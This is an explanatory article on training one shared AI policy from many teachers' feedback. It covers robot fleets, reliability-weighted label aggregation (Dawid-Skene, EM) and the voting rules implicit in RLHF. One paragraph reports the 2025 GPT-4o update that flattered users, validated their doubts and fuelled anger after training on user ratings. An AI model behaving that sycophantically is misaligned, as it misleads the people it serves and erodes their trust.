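# Many overseers training many agents that share one policy

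## Many teachers, many agents, one policy

Many AI systems learn from several people's feedback at once, and often the system is a single program running in many places. A company may run a hundred warehouse robots on the same software, with ten employees on call to correct them. A chatbot may hold many conversations at once while its users rate the answers. In both cases, everyone is teaching the same program, so one person's correction to one copy can change the behaviour of every other copy.

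In this field, a *teacher* is a person or AI system whose feedback trains the agents. An *agent* is one robot, program or running copy of a model that acts on its own observations. The *policy* is the learned rule that selects an agent's actions based on its observations.

### Notation

M teachers, indexed by j, oversee N agents, indexed by i. Agent i receives an observation oᵢ and takes an action aᵢ. The shared policy π(a | o; θ) gives the probability of action a after observation o, and training adjusts its parameters θ. Teacher j's feedback on agent i is fᵢⱼ. Most teacher-agent pairs have no feedback, because N is usually much larger than M. Robohub's *Interactive fleet learning* (2023) describes ratios of ten or more robots per human.

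In the simplest kind of training, a computer searches for the θ that makes a total loss as small as possible:

L(θ) = Σᵢ Σⱼ ℓ(fᵢⱼ, θ)

The term ℓ measures how badly the current policy fits one piece of feedback. The feedback is indexed by overseer and agent but θ is not, so the sum discards who gave the feedback and which agent they were watching. A designer who wants to keep that information has to add it explicitly. Most disputes in this field are about what should replace the plain sum.

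### Fleets, swarms, language-model teams and chatbots

A *fleet* is a set of agents that run one policy in separate environments and need not coordinate, such as robot arms that each work over their own bin. When a robot cannot handle a situation, a remote operator takes control, and the operator's recorded actions are used in the next round of training. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, improved a single policy this way on 16 two-armed robots, combining the robots' own attempts with human interventions. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a fleet of up to 96 robots. After an initial phase of expert teaching, its operators supplied no actions and only marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene. Robots in that fleet could run slightly different versions of the policy during training, so a lesson from one robot reached the others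 with some delay.

A *swarm* acts in one environment and produces a collective result that none of its members could produce alone, as when a dozen small robots push a crate. Robohub distinguishes swarm robots, which are typically cheap and coordinate toward a common objective, from fleet robots, which work in parallel. The difference matters to a teacher because someone who sees one arm in a fleet drop a parcel knows which arm to correct, but may have no idea which robot was at fault when a swarm's crate drifts sideways.

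Teams of language-model agents divide a job into roles, such as planner, programmer and checker. *UnityMAS-O* (2026), a software framework for training such teams, has an explicit setting for which model runs each role. All roles can share one model, each role can have its own, or related roles can share one. When all roles share one model, the planner and checker differ only in their instructions, their inputs and outputs, and their place in the workflow.

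The many running copies of one chatbot are the largest case. Each conversation is an agent in the sense used here, and some of the teachers are members of the public. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The rollout took only two days, and the company began to withdraw the update three days after it finished. OpenAI had changed several things at once and did not blame the ratings alone, though it thought they had probably amplified the shift.

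### What teachers send, and how it changes θ

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and classifies the feedback in them along nine dimensions. Four forms of feedback are enough to follow the arguments about shared policies.

In a *demonstration*, the teacher performs the task and the policy learns to copy the teacher. Training adjusts θ so that the policy's action at each recorded observation comes close to the teacher's. Researchers call this behavioural cloning. A well-known weakness is that a small mistake leads the agent into a situation the demonstrations never covered, where it makes a larger one.

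A *takeover* addresses that weakness. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) let a partly trained policy drive a car until a human judged the situation unsafe. The human then took full control, steered back to safety and handed control back. The researchers added only the human's actions during these recoveries to the training data, then retrained the policy on everything collected so far. They began with 10,000 demonstrated actions and added roughly 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, this policy learned faster and more steadily than one trained on further demonstrations, as measured by how often the car collided or left the road. Takeovers should also become rarer as the policy improves. In the multi-robot system *ARMADA* (2025), the rate of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points over two rounds of retraining.

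*Approval or disapproval* requires less of the teacher, who only has to recognise good behaviour. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) had people watch a program play Tetris and signal "good" or "bad". The program fitted a model to predict the signal, then chose the move the model scored highest. By its third game it cleared about 66 lines, against 5 for the best of the self-taught programs they compared it with, though some of those eventually cleared hundreds of thousands after thousands of games. Knox and Stone also noted that a teacher's standards rise as the learner improves, so even a single teacher may praise a move early on and criticise the same move later.

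In a *comparison*, the teacher sees two behaviours and picks the better one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of video clips one or two seconds long. The contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer. The method needed human judgement on less than 1% of the agent's activity.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons can in principle leave strictly less ambiguity about what teachers want than demonstrations or corrections. The reason is that a demonstration shows only that the chosen behaviour beats others from the same starting point, whereas a comparison can rank any two behaviours. The proof covers everything each type of feedback could ever reveal, so a teacher with limited time may still convey more by demonstrating.

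### Reward models and the policy gradient

Unlike demonstrations and takeovers, approval and comparisons only judge behaviour and don't supply actions to copy. Using these judgments to improve θ usually takes *reinforcement learning*, in which the agent tries things and receives a number called the reward, and training makes the well-rewarded actions more likely. No teacher has time to score every action, so designers train a *reward model*, written r, to predict how teachers would score a behaviour.

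For comparisons the usual starting point is the Bradley-Terry formula, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out as follows for two behaviours A and B:

P(teacher prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which rises from 0 to 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give one half, and a lead of one point gives about 0.73. Fitting the model means adjusting r to minimize the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all recorded comparisons.

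The *policy gradient* then changes the policy itself:

θ ← θ + α · Ψ · ∇ log π(a | o; θ)

The last factor is the direction to move θ to make action a more likely. Ψ measures how good the action was, often as its reward minus an average, and α sets the size of the step. The update makes an action more likely if it did better than average and less likely if it did worse.

In the standard model, r has no index j, which means that all teachers are assumed to share one scale of quality. The model treats disagreement as noise around that scale. To allow for error, Christiano and colleagues added a flat 10% chance that the human answers at random, the same for every contractor.

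### Three teachers and four delivery robots

A small example shows what pooling does. Four delivery robots run the same policy, and each meets the same obstacle in the middle of a pavement. A steering command of −1 means hard left, 0 means straight ahead and +1 means hard right. Of the three teachers who demonstrate what to do, two command −1 and the third commands +1. The robots can safely pass the obstacle on either side.

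Suppose the policy outputs one number a for this view, and the designer fits it by squared error. The total loss is

(a + 1)² + (a + 1)² + (a − 1)²

Its slope, 2(3a + 1), is zero at a = −1/3. The loss there is about 2.67, compared with 4 for going hard left and 8 for going hard right. A slight drift to the left therefore minimizes the loss the designer chose, although no teacher wanted it and it may well take the robot into the obstacle. The best single prediction under squared error is always the average of the demonstrated actions, and *Primary-Fine Decoupling for Action Generation in Robotic Imitation* (2026) shows that the gap between "go left" and "go right" then remains as error that further fitting cannot remove.

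Other methods produce different behaviour from the same three commands. Minimising absolute error instead of squared error gives the median, −1, which is what the majority commanded. A policy that learns the distribution of the commands goes left two-thirds of the time and right one-third of the time. If the teachers compare the two routes, the Bradley-Terry formula gives left a reward ln 2 (about 0.69) points higher than right, and a policy that simply maximises this reward always goes left. In this example, the choice of loss function determines how disagreements are settled, even though nobody deliberately chose a rule for settling them.

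*ElevateHead* (Yang, 2026) tested how much damage averaging does, using a simulated robot with an obstacle in its path. With two demonstrated routes, policies that picked one route had a success rate 72 percentage points higher than a policy that averaged them. The gap vanished when the average of the two routes also reached the goal, and it shrank when the robot's starting position partly indicated which way to go. Yang did not reproduce the pattern on other tasks. On one of them, averaging policies went from total failure to total success when they chose a new action plan every two steps instead of every ten. So averaging is most dangerous when nothing in the robot's view favours either side and the robot follows a plan for some time before choosing a new one.

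Variety among teachers can help. *CrowdMAPS* (Song, Chandirasekar and colleagues, 2026) asked 47 people, most of whom had never used a robot arm, to mark alternative actions for situations that a real robot had already met. Moving from one action per situation to ten raised average success from 38.7% to 74.2%. But a researcher had first checked every submission and discarded those that were physically unsound or departed from a strategy fixed in advance. On one task, only about half were kept.

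Suppose the third teacher now corrects robot 3. She sees it drifting toward the obstacle, takes control and steers hard right. Her command is added to the data, which are now −1, −1, +1, +1, and the next squared-error fit gives a = 0. Robot 3 needed a firmer turn, but after the update it drives straight at the obstacle, and so do robots 1, 2 and 4, whose behaviour she never saw. If robot 3's camera had shown something different, such as a wall on the left, a flexible enough policy could have learned to turn right there without changing the other robots' behaviour much. How far a shared policy can make such distinctions is disputed.

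### Where researchers disagree

One dispute is over how to combine teachers. The third teacher may have made a mistake, in which case she should count for less. She may instead have seen a hazard that the others missed, or simply prefer the right-hand side, and then it is less clear what the correct answer would be. *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (2026) considers experts who trade off several goals in different ways. Learning from each expert separately requires a large dataset from each. Pooling all the data can fail even when the data is unlimited, because the resulting policy may serve the goals worse than another available policy.

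Researchers also disagree about whom to reward. Suppose the four robots share one narrow entrance and the operator gives a single score for all the morning's deliveries. If robot 2 blocks the entrance for an hour, all four robots receive a lower score, and since they share θ, the update may discourage what the other three did well. Scoring each robot on its own parcels avoids this, but it doesn't reward robot 2 for moving aside.

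Sharing a policy lets every robot benefit from every correction, which is very useful when teachers are few. But it also spreads every bad correction, and a single θ has to work for robots that may carry different loads on different streets. With separate policies, the third teacher's mistake would affect only robot 3, but the same lesson would have to be taught four times.

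## Weighing teachers by how reliable they are

Some disagreements between teachers have a right answer. When one radiologist calls a lesion malignant and another calls it benign, a biopsy can usually show who was wrong. In such cases there is little reason to weight all teachers equally, since some make far more mistakes than others. Weighting is practical because a designer can often estimate each teacher's error rate without knowing the right answers.

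### When one teacher should outvote two

Suppose three teachers watch a clip of a robot. One, who is right 90% of the time, says "good". The other two, who are each right 60% of the time, say "bad". Assume that good and bad behaviour are equally common and that the teachers make mistakes independently.

If the behaviour was good, the first teacher was right and the other two were wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it was bad, the probability of the same three answers is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The odds of "good" are therefore 4 to 1, and the minority is right with probability 0.8. Dividing the first teacher's odds of being right by the product of the other two teachers' odds gives the same result more quickly: 9/(1.5 × 1.5) = 4.

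Taking logarithms turns this into a weighted vote, in which a teacher with reliability p has weight ln[p/(1 − p)]. The weight is 2.20 at 90% reliability and 0.41 at 60%, so it takes six of the weaker teachers to outvote the stronger one. A teacher who is right half the time has zero weight. One who is right 10% of the time has a weight of −2.20, so a "bad" from this teacher is strong evidence for "good".

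### Estimating error rates without the answers

The reliabilities can be worked out from how often the teachers agree. Two teachers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If A₁₂ is their rate of agreement, and c stands for 2p − 1, a little algebra gives

2A₁₂ − 1 = c₁c₂

In the example, the first teacher agrees with each of the others on 58% of clips, and the other two agree with each other on 52%. So c₁c₂ and c₁c₃ are both 0.16, and c₂c₃ is 0.04. Then c₁² = 0.16 × 0.16/0.04 = 0.64, so c₁ is 0.8. The first teacher's reliability is therefore 90%, which we can calculate without knowing which clips were good.

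But c₁ = −0.8 fits the same agreement rates, and would mean the teachers are right 10%, 40% and 40% of the time. To rule that out, the designer has to assume that teachers are mostly better than chance. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) similarly point out in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* that if too many people deliberately give wrong labels, the method cannot distinguish correct labels from wrong ones.

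The classic method comes from medicine, where several doctors may record different answers from the same patient. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, gave each doctor a table of error rates, now usually called a confusion matrix. Its entries are the probabilities of each recorded answer given each true answer. They estimated the tables by expectation-maximisation, or EM, which works as follows:

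1. Start with a provisional answer for every item, such as the majority's.
2. Treat the provisional answers as true, and count how often each teacher gave each response to each kind of item. This yields the error rates, and also how common each true answer is.
3. Use those rates and Bayes' rule to recompute the probability of each answer for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, now counting each item in proportion to those probabilities, until the numbers settle.

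Each round makes the observed labels at least as probable as before, but the process can settle on a solution that is not the best.

If the three teachers above rate 100 clips and the counts match the probabilities exactly, all three agree on 34 clips, the first teacher dissents alone on 18, and each of the others dissents alone on 24. Measured against the majority, the first teacher scores 82% and the others 76%, so the first teacher's lone dissents initially look wrong more often than right. Re-estimation widens the gap between the scores, and after five more rounds those dissents look slightly more likely to be right than wrong. After many more rounds, the estimates reach 90%, 60% and 60%. Dawid and Skene described EM as "slow but sure". In a real sample of 100 clips, the counts would vary by chance, and the estimates could be well off.

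A full table of error rates is more useful than a single reliability score. Passonneau and Carpenter point out that an annotator who gives the same label 90% of the time, whatever the item, has no effect on the result. A biased annotator can still be informative, because the model corrects for the bias. In one of their examples, two of three annotators choose a category, but the model gives it a probability of only 11%, partly because just a fifth of all items belong to it. They used the model on word meanings labelled by online workers, and collected those labels for less than half the cost of the conventional approach.

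### Learning the task and the teachers together

Dawid and Skene's method looks only at the labels. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, added the thing being labelled. They trained a classifier on features of each medical image while estimating the radiologists' error rates, and let each estimate improve the other. With two possible labels, 1 for malignant and 0 for benign, the log-odds that lesion i is malignant become

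w·xᵢ + constant + Σⱼ yᵢⱼ [logit(αⱼ) + logit(βⱼ)]

Here xᵢ holds the image's features, w holds the classifier's learned weights, and yᵢⱼ is radiologist j's label. The sensitivity αⱼ is the share of malignant lesions that radiologist j labels correctly, and the specificity βⱼ is the share of benign lesions that radiologist j labels correctly. Logit(p) is ln[p/(1 − p)], the weight from the earlier example. The classifier's prediction in effect counts as another vote alongside the radiologists' labels.

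Raykar and colleagues first tested this on 2,115 regions from mammograms with known biopsy results, using five simulated radiologists: two experts and three novices. They scored each classifier by the probability that it ranks a random malignant region above a random benign one. The joint method, which estimates the labels and trains the classifier together, scored 0.913, compared with 0.882 for a classifier trained on majority votes and 0.915 for one trained on the biopsy results. Estimating the labels first and then training the classifier did worse than the joint method.

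The simulated radiologists are an easy test because they err exactly as the model assumes. The researchers also had four real radiologists assess 75 breast lesions. On this data, the joint method's classifier scored 0.879 and the majority-vote classifier scored 0.828. The estimated labels barely improved, from 0.937 with majority voting to 0.944 with the joint method. On a language task with 164 online workers, the joint method needed fewer workers than majority voting to reach a given accuracy.

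In that language task, 94% of the possible worker-item pairs had no label. Feedback on a robot fleet is likely to be as sparse, since two operators may seldom see the same incident. With a jointly trained classifier or reward model, operators can still be compared by how well each one's feedback fits what the model has learned from everyone's feedback.

### Imperfect trainers in reinforcement learning

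An agent that also receives rewards from its environment has another way to check its teachers. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, built on an earlier method called Advise, in which a trainer marks actions "right" or "wrong". Let Δ(a) be the number of "right" marks minus the number of "wrong" marks for action a in a given situation, and let C be the trainer's consistency, meaning the probability that a mark is correct. Advise gives each action a probability proportional to

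C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions)

If a trainer with C = 0.8 has given two net "correct" marks to turning left and none to turning right, the feedback favours left by 0.8² to 0.2², or 16 to 1. With C = 0.2, the same marks favour right by 16 to 1. The agent multiplies the probabilities from the feedback by those it has learned from its own rewards.

The original method required a known value for C, the trainer's consistency, and allowed only one trainer. Yamagata and colleagues used EM to estimate a separate C for each trainer, with the agent's own experience as evidence about which action was best, and multiplied the trainers' probabilities together. They tested the method on a small Pac-Man game with eight simulated trainers, whose consistencies ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. Each estimate converged on the true value, and the agent learned faster than without feedback or with C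 fixed at 0.8 for everyone. A trainer who was right 20% of the time was about as useful as one who was right 80% of the time. The game's rewards help because they give the agent evidence, independent of the other trainers, about which trainers are usually wrong.

*MTIRL* (multi-trainer interactive reinforcement learning; Guo, Norman and Gerding, 2022) addresses the harder case in which trainers supply the only reward. Each trainer starts with a trust score of 0.5. After each combined verdict, the system raises the scores of trainers who agreed with it and lowers the scores of those who didn't, with larger changes when the verdict was clear-cut. An early wrong verdict therefore lowers the scores of the trainers who were right. To limit this risk, the system starts with a simple vote weighted by trust and moves gradually to the Bayesian calculation as evidence builds up.

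The simulation had 50 trainers and 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and each trainer answered about a tenth of the questions. The combined rule was the most accurate in almost every setting. Simple voting did slightly better when all trainers were equally reliable and right less than 75% of the time, which makes sense because there were no differences in reliability to find. Of the 900 statistical comparisons, 487 showed a significant difference.

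In a second experiment, five simulated trainers taught an agent to cross a grid without falling off a cliff. The system stored earlier feedback and asked the trainers again mainly where the stored verdict was doubtful. At most levels of trainer quality, this produced better policies than asking after every action, with roughly a tenth of the questions. Guo and colleagues suggest that asking every time sometimes replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one.

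The same approach works for comparisons between two behaviours. In *Crowd-PrefRL*, Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) record each teacher's preference as +1 or −1 and calculate how each pair of teachers' answers vary together (their covariance). If errors are independent, this covariance is proportional to the product c₁c₂ from the agreement calculation above. The leading eigenvector of the table of covariances, which captures its main pattern, then gives each teacher's weight without EM or any settings to tune.

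All the teachers in that study were simulated too. Most had error rates between 15% and 40%, close to the range an earlier study had found in people. Across 300 crowds of 7, 11 or 15 teachers, the weighted vote beat a simple majority vote about 90% of the time, usually by no more than 4 percentage points. The researchers then trained simulated walking and running robots with two crowds of 15. Weighting made the robots learn noticeably better with the crowd whose error rate it had cut by about 4 points, but only slightly better with the crowd whose error rate it had barely changed. The method requires every teacher to answer every question, which would be impractical for a large fleet.

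### Deciding whom to ask

Expert teachers are often expensive, so a designer may prefer to choose which teacher to ask before posing a question. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, studied how to pick the teacher whose answer would be most informative, assuming each teacher's error rate was known. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, extended this to an agent that must act as well as learn.

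Their framework is called the Hidden Utility Bandit. At each step the agent either takes an action, which earns a reward it cannot see, or pays to ask a teacher which of two outcomes is better. Teachers differ in cost and in rationality, written β. A teacher prefers outcome A to outcome B with probability

σ(β[U(A) − U(B)])

where U is the true value of an outcome. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the difference in value multiplied by β. At β = 0 the answers are random, and as β grows they become perfectly accurate. The agent keeps track of how probable each possible set of values is, and simulates future steps to decide whether another question is worth its cost.

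The most accurate teacher is not always the best one to ask. In one example, a system recommends conferences to a student, and the best choice depends on how much more relevant applied papers are than papers about benchmarks. A near-perfect teacher always prefers the applied paper, whether it is ahead by one point or by three. A teacher with β = 0.5 prefers it 62% of the time when it is ahead by one point and 82% when it is ahead by three, so repeated answers reveal the size of the gap.

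Freedman and colleagues ran 20 versions of this problem with three simulated professors, whose β values were 0, 0.01 and 50. Active teacher selection earned more reward than methods that asked questions for a fixed period and then stopped. When the agent could choose when to ask but not whom, it usually failed to identify the best conference. But the fixed-period methods always asked the professor with β = 0.01, whose answers were close to random. Part of the gain therefore came from avoiding a bad teacher, which a much simpler rule could also have done.

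A second simulation treated three kinds of COVID-19 test as the teachers in a vaccine trial, with costs from $1.20 for a symptom survey to $62 for a laboratory test. Active selection found the best vaccine while running few expensive tests. A method that assigned vaccines at random earned slightly more because it spent nothing on tests, but it never identified which vaccine worked.

The framework needs an estimate of each teacher's β, which Freedman and colleagues get by asking every teacher to compare the same two outcomes, when the better one is already known. In simulations the mean squared error was 0.061, which implies typical errors of about 0.25 on a scale where the better teacher scores 1. The method tracks the probability of every possible set of values, so it does not yet extend to reward models the size of a neural network.

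### Reliability weights in language-model training

Researchers have since brought EM into the training of language models, where the data usually come from many annotators of mixed quality. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate a reliability η for each annotator while the model trains. If the current model gives probability p to the preference an annotator recorded, the estimated probability that the label is correct is

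w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)]

The annotator's new η is the average of w over all of that person's labels. Training then pushes the model toward the recorded preference with weight w and toward the opposite preference with weight 1 − w. Each comparison needs only one annotator, because the model's predictions take the place of a second annotator's label.

Adding this to four standard training methods generally improved two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The largest gain was 7.0 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's. The method also helped on MultiPref, a dataset with several real annotators. Cao and colleagues prove that it recovers the true reliabilities if the model's probabilities already match the true preferences. The probabilities don't match during training, so the model's mistakes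 can lower the scores of annotators who were right.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, follow Dawid and Skene more closely. They estimate a confusion matrix for each annotator, with "tie" as a third possible answer, and use the matrices to infer which response was better. They then give less weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators disagree, so a 3–2 split counts for less than a 5–0 vote. An evenly divided comparison still gets half the maximum weight. Their method outperformed standard ones on several benchmarks.

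### Skill that depends on the situation

All these methods give a teacher a fixed set of error rates, but people are better at some things than others. Suppose an operator is right 95% of the time in daylight and 45% of the time at night, and works both shifts equally. Her average reliability is 70%, which gives her a weight of 0.85. Her weight should be 2.94 in daylight and slightly below zero at night, so the average is much too low for one shift and much too high for the other. A shared policy then spreads the effects of her poor night-time corrections to every robot.

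Raykar and colleagues acknowledge that some radiologists are especially good at detecting certain kinds of lesion, and that radiologists' errors are correlated, which violates the assumption that their errors are independent. Yamagata and colleagues average each trainer's consistency over all situations, and suggest estimating it separately for groups of situations as a next step. That would help the night-shift operator, but it would leave less feedback for each estimate.

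The difficulty of the items can also distort the scores. Huang and colleagues argue that their method does not unfairly penalise annotators who receive ambiguous comparisons. This is partly true, because when other annotators are split too, the inferred answer is uncertain and disagreeing lowers an annotator's score only slightly. But their confusion matrices do not vary with the item, so an annotator given mostly hard cases can still look less skilled than one given easy ones. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) criticises Dawid and Skene's model on similar grounds, and adds terms for how difficult each item is, how well it separates good raters from bad, and how easy it is to guess.

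### Teachers who want something different

The most serious objection is that the method can mistake a difference in preference for unreliability. Suppose 80% of annotators consistently prefer short answers and 20% consistently prefer detailed ones. The model learns to give short answers a probability of 0.8. If everyone starts at a reliability of 0.7, Cao and colleagues' formula lowers the reliability of those who prefer detail to 0.37 after one round, 0.13 after two and 0.04 after three, even if the model's probabilities never change. It raises everyone else's reliability above 0.97. Training then treats nearly every preference for detail as evidence that people want short answers.

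Huang and colleagues write that the "true preference" in their model is a statistical summary, not meant to impose one objectively correct answer. In training, though, the model being trained learns to prefer whichever response the "true preference" favours. Freedman and colleagues warn of a related danger when an agent chooses its own teachers. It may rarely ask some groups anything if the rationality estimates are biased against them.

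One possible reply is to use the weights to find the minority. Chhan and colleagues simulated 15 teachers judging a hopping robot, 11 of whom wanted it to move forward and 4 of whom wanted it to jump high. Early in training, the two groups' weights fell on opposite sides of a point near zero. With 110 teachers in one group and 40 in the other, a standard clustering method separated them fairly reliably. When the researchers combined the answers within each inferred group, the resulting labels were wrong about 1% of the time for the minority and never for the majority.

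Later in training, the same test found no minority. By then the robot had learned to jump high while moving forward, so the two groups no longer disagreed about the clips they saw. A designer who ran the test only then would not learn that the teachers had different goals, and the teachers could disagree again when a new task forced a choice between speed and height.

A negative weight also cannot show why a teacher disagrees. Chhan and colleagues adopted a weighting method with a proof that it can expose a "cartel", a small group trying to steer the result away from the truth. They reinterpret the cartel as a minority with its own goals. The calculation is the same in both cases, so somebody has to find out whether the dissenting teachers are saboteurs or want something different, such as a robot that jumps. If they do want something different, better estimates of reliability will not settle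 how much their wishes should count. Freedman and colleagues limit their framework to teachers who share the same underlying values, and leave cases where values differ to social choice theory, the study of how groups make collective decisions.

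## Combining teachers' preferences with voting rules

A resident may want delivery robots to take the busy street while a shopkeeper wants them to take the quiet one. Both may be perfectly reliable teachers, so better estimates of their error rates can't determine which street a shared policy should take. Any method that pools their feedback still picks a street, so it already works as a voting rule. On this view, designers should choose that rule deliberately, but at present they seldom explain their choice. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) examines reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training chatbots on people's comparisons, and finds that technical reports often omit some or all of the reasons for such decisions.

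The method of combining preferences matters less when teachers want roughly the same thing. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia assume that each teacher's reward differs slightly from one underlying reward. A policy that matches the teachers' average behaviour is then close to optimal, and in the worst case no method can do better, even with unlimited demonstrations. The problem is harder when the teachers share no underlying reward.

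### The voting rule inside preference learning

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) showed that ordinary preference learning uses the Borda voting rule. When a designer fits the Bradley-Terry formula to comparisons from a mixed population, the reward model ranks the options by their *Borda count*, the share of comparisons an option wins, averaged over all the options it could face. In an election, the Borda rule gives an option one point for every rival below it on each ballot, which produces the same order.

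The reason is fairly simple. Once the loss is as low as it can go, raising or lowering the score r(a) no longer helps. That happens when the wins the model predicts for option a add up to the wins a actually gets:

Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b P(a random teacher prefers a to b)

The left side is larger for options with higher scores, so an option with more wins must have a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the options, and a reward model flexible enough to give each option any score.

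Suppose 60% of teachers rank three routes A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Route A wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival, so its Borda count is 0.6. Route B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, so its Borda count is 0.7. A policy that maximises the learned reward takes B, although a majority prefers A to both alternatives. B is arguably a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But if the designer leaves C out of the comparisons, A wins, so the result depends on a route that nobody ranks first.

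With only two options, the Borda count is a majority vote, which can harm a minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on everyone's comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which benefits most users slightly but deprives poorer students of advice they badly need.

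The researchers also studied a real dataset in which some comparisons recorded which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained on the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer higher 52.4% of the time, one trained on the harmlessness data 3.7%, and one trained on both 25.1%. They then trained a model to predict a range of possible scores for each answer, which is wide where the teachers' judgements conflict. Ranking answers by the bottom of that range cut the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. This is in effect a more cautious voting rule, because an answer that some teachers strongly reject ranks low however much the others like it.

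### What comparisons leave out

Suppose 60% of teachers value route A at 1 and route B at 0.9, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. If everyone always picks the route they value more, A wins 60% of the comparisons. But A's average utility is 0.6, and B's is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94. A comparison records which route a teacher prefers but not by how much, so the majority's mild preference outweighs the minority's strong one.

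Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove a similar result about choosing between whole models. If one model fixes a factual error on one prompt and another improves the style on a different prompt, comparing answers cannot show which improvement matters more.

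One reply is that real teachers are inconsistent, and their inconsistency shows how much they care, as in the conference example. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) therefore assumes that each teacher answers according to a personal Bradley-Terry formula with rationality β. In the two-route example with β = 5, majority teachers pick A only 62% of the time, and minority teachers almost never do. A then wins about 38% of all comparisons, so pooling correctly chooses B. The pooled comparisons favour A only when β is above about 16, where majority teachers pick A, which they prefer by 0.1, at least five times in six. The example is therefore a problem mainly when teachers are very consistent.

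Another option is to ask teachers how much they care. Whitfill and Slocum collected 25,000 judgements of how much people would pay for a better answer. Models trained on these judgements as well as comparisons did better than models trained on comparisons alone, including on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark. But using these amounts as votes would favour richer teachers, who can offer more for the same improvement.

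One can also doubt that strong feelings should carry extra weight. The Borda count in effect replaces each teacher's utility for an option with the option's rank, which limits how far an extreme opinion can move the result. Siththaranjan and colleagues consider this harmful in the Pell Grant case but add that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### How much average utility a rule can lose

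Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by *distortion*, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method actually delivers, in the worst case. Utilities run from 0 to 1. If each teacher answers one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β)

which is close to β/2 when β is large. For β = 5, D is about 2.5, so the best possible guarantee is 39% of the highest achievable average.

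Some loss is unavoidable because very different populations can produce identical data. For example, a small minority might value one answer at 1 and the rest at 0, while the majority gives a tiny value to every answer except that one. With the right group sizes, every answer wins exactly half its comparisons. The data then do not show which answer is the minority's favourite, even though its average utility is D times that of any other answer.

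Gölz and colleagues showed that the Borda count's distortion is at least about β and grows no faster than β². Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, tightened the upper limit to 2D, which guarantees about 20% of the best average when β = 5. They proved the same limit for the Copeland rule, which picks the option that wins the most head-to-head majority votes. Rules that use only first choices can do much worse. If a designer picks one randomly chosen teacher's favourite, the worst-case loss grows in proportion to the number of options. All these figures are for the worst-case population, and a typical loss may be far smaller.

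Nash learning from human feedback has the best guarantee, D itself. It looks for a policy that no other policy beats in more than half of comparisons, without assigning scores to answers. That policy can be a random mixture of answers. In the two-route example, the method would still choose A if teachers never made mistakes, because A wins a majority.

The methods differ more in practice because designers usually keep a trained model close to the original. Under that restriction, the worst-case loss of RLHF can grow exponentially with β, while Nash learning keeps its guarantee relative to the best policy allowed. In an example from Gölz and colleagues, nearly all comparisons set answer a or b against a popular answer c, so the fitted scores mostly reflect how well a and b do against c. Answer b can score higher than a because a tiny minority loves it, even though a has a much higher average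 utility. If the original model almost never gives answer c, the trained model can't move far towards c and ends up giving b.

### Putting the worst-off group first

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) look for the policy that maximizes the utility of the worst-off group of teachers, rather than average utility. They argue against using a single reward model by proving that it must leave a gap between the utility a group gets and the utility it could have had. Their lower bound on this gap grows as the group becomes smaller and its preferences more unusual.

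The method starts with several reward models, one for each expected group of teachers. It assigns each teacher to the model that best predicts that teacher's comparisons, refits each model to its own teachers, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. It then trains the policy in rounds, each time finding the group whose reward is lowest under the current policy and improving the policy for that group.

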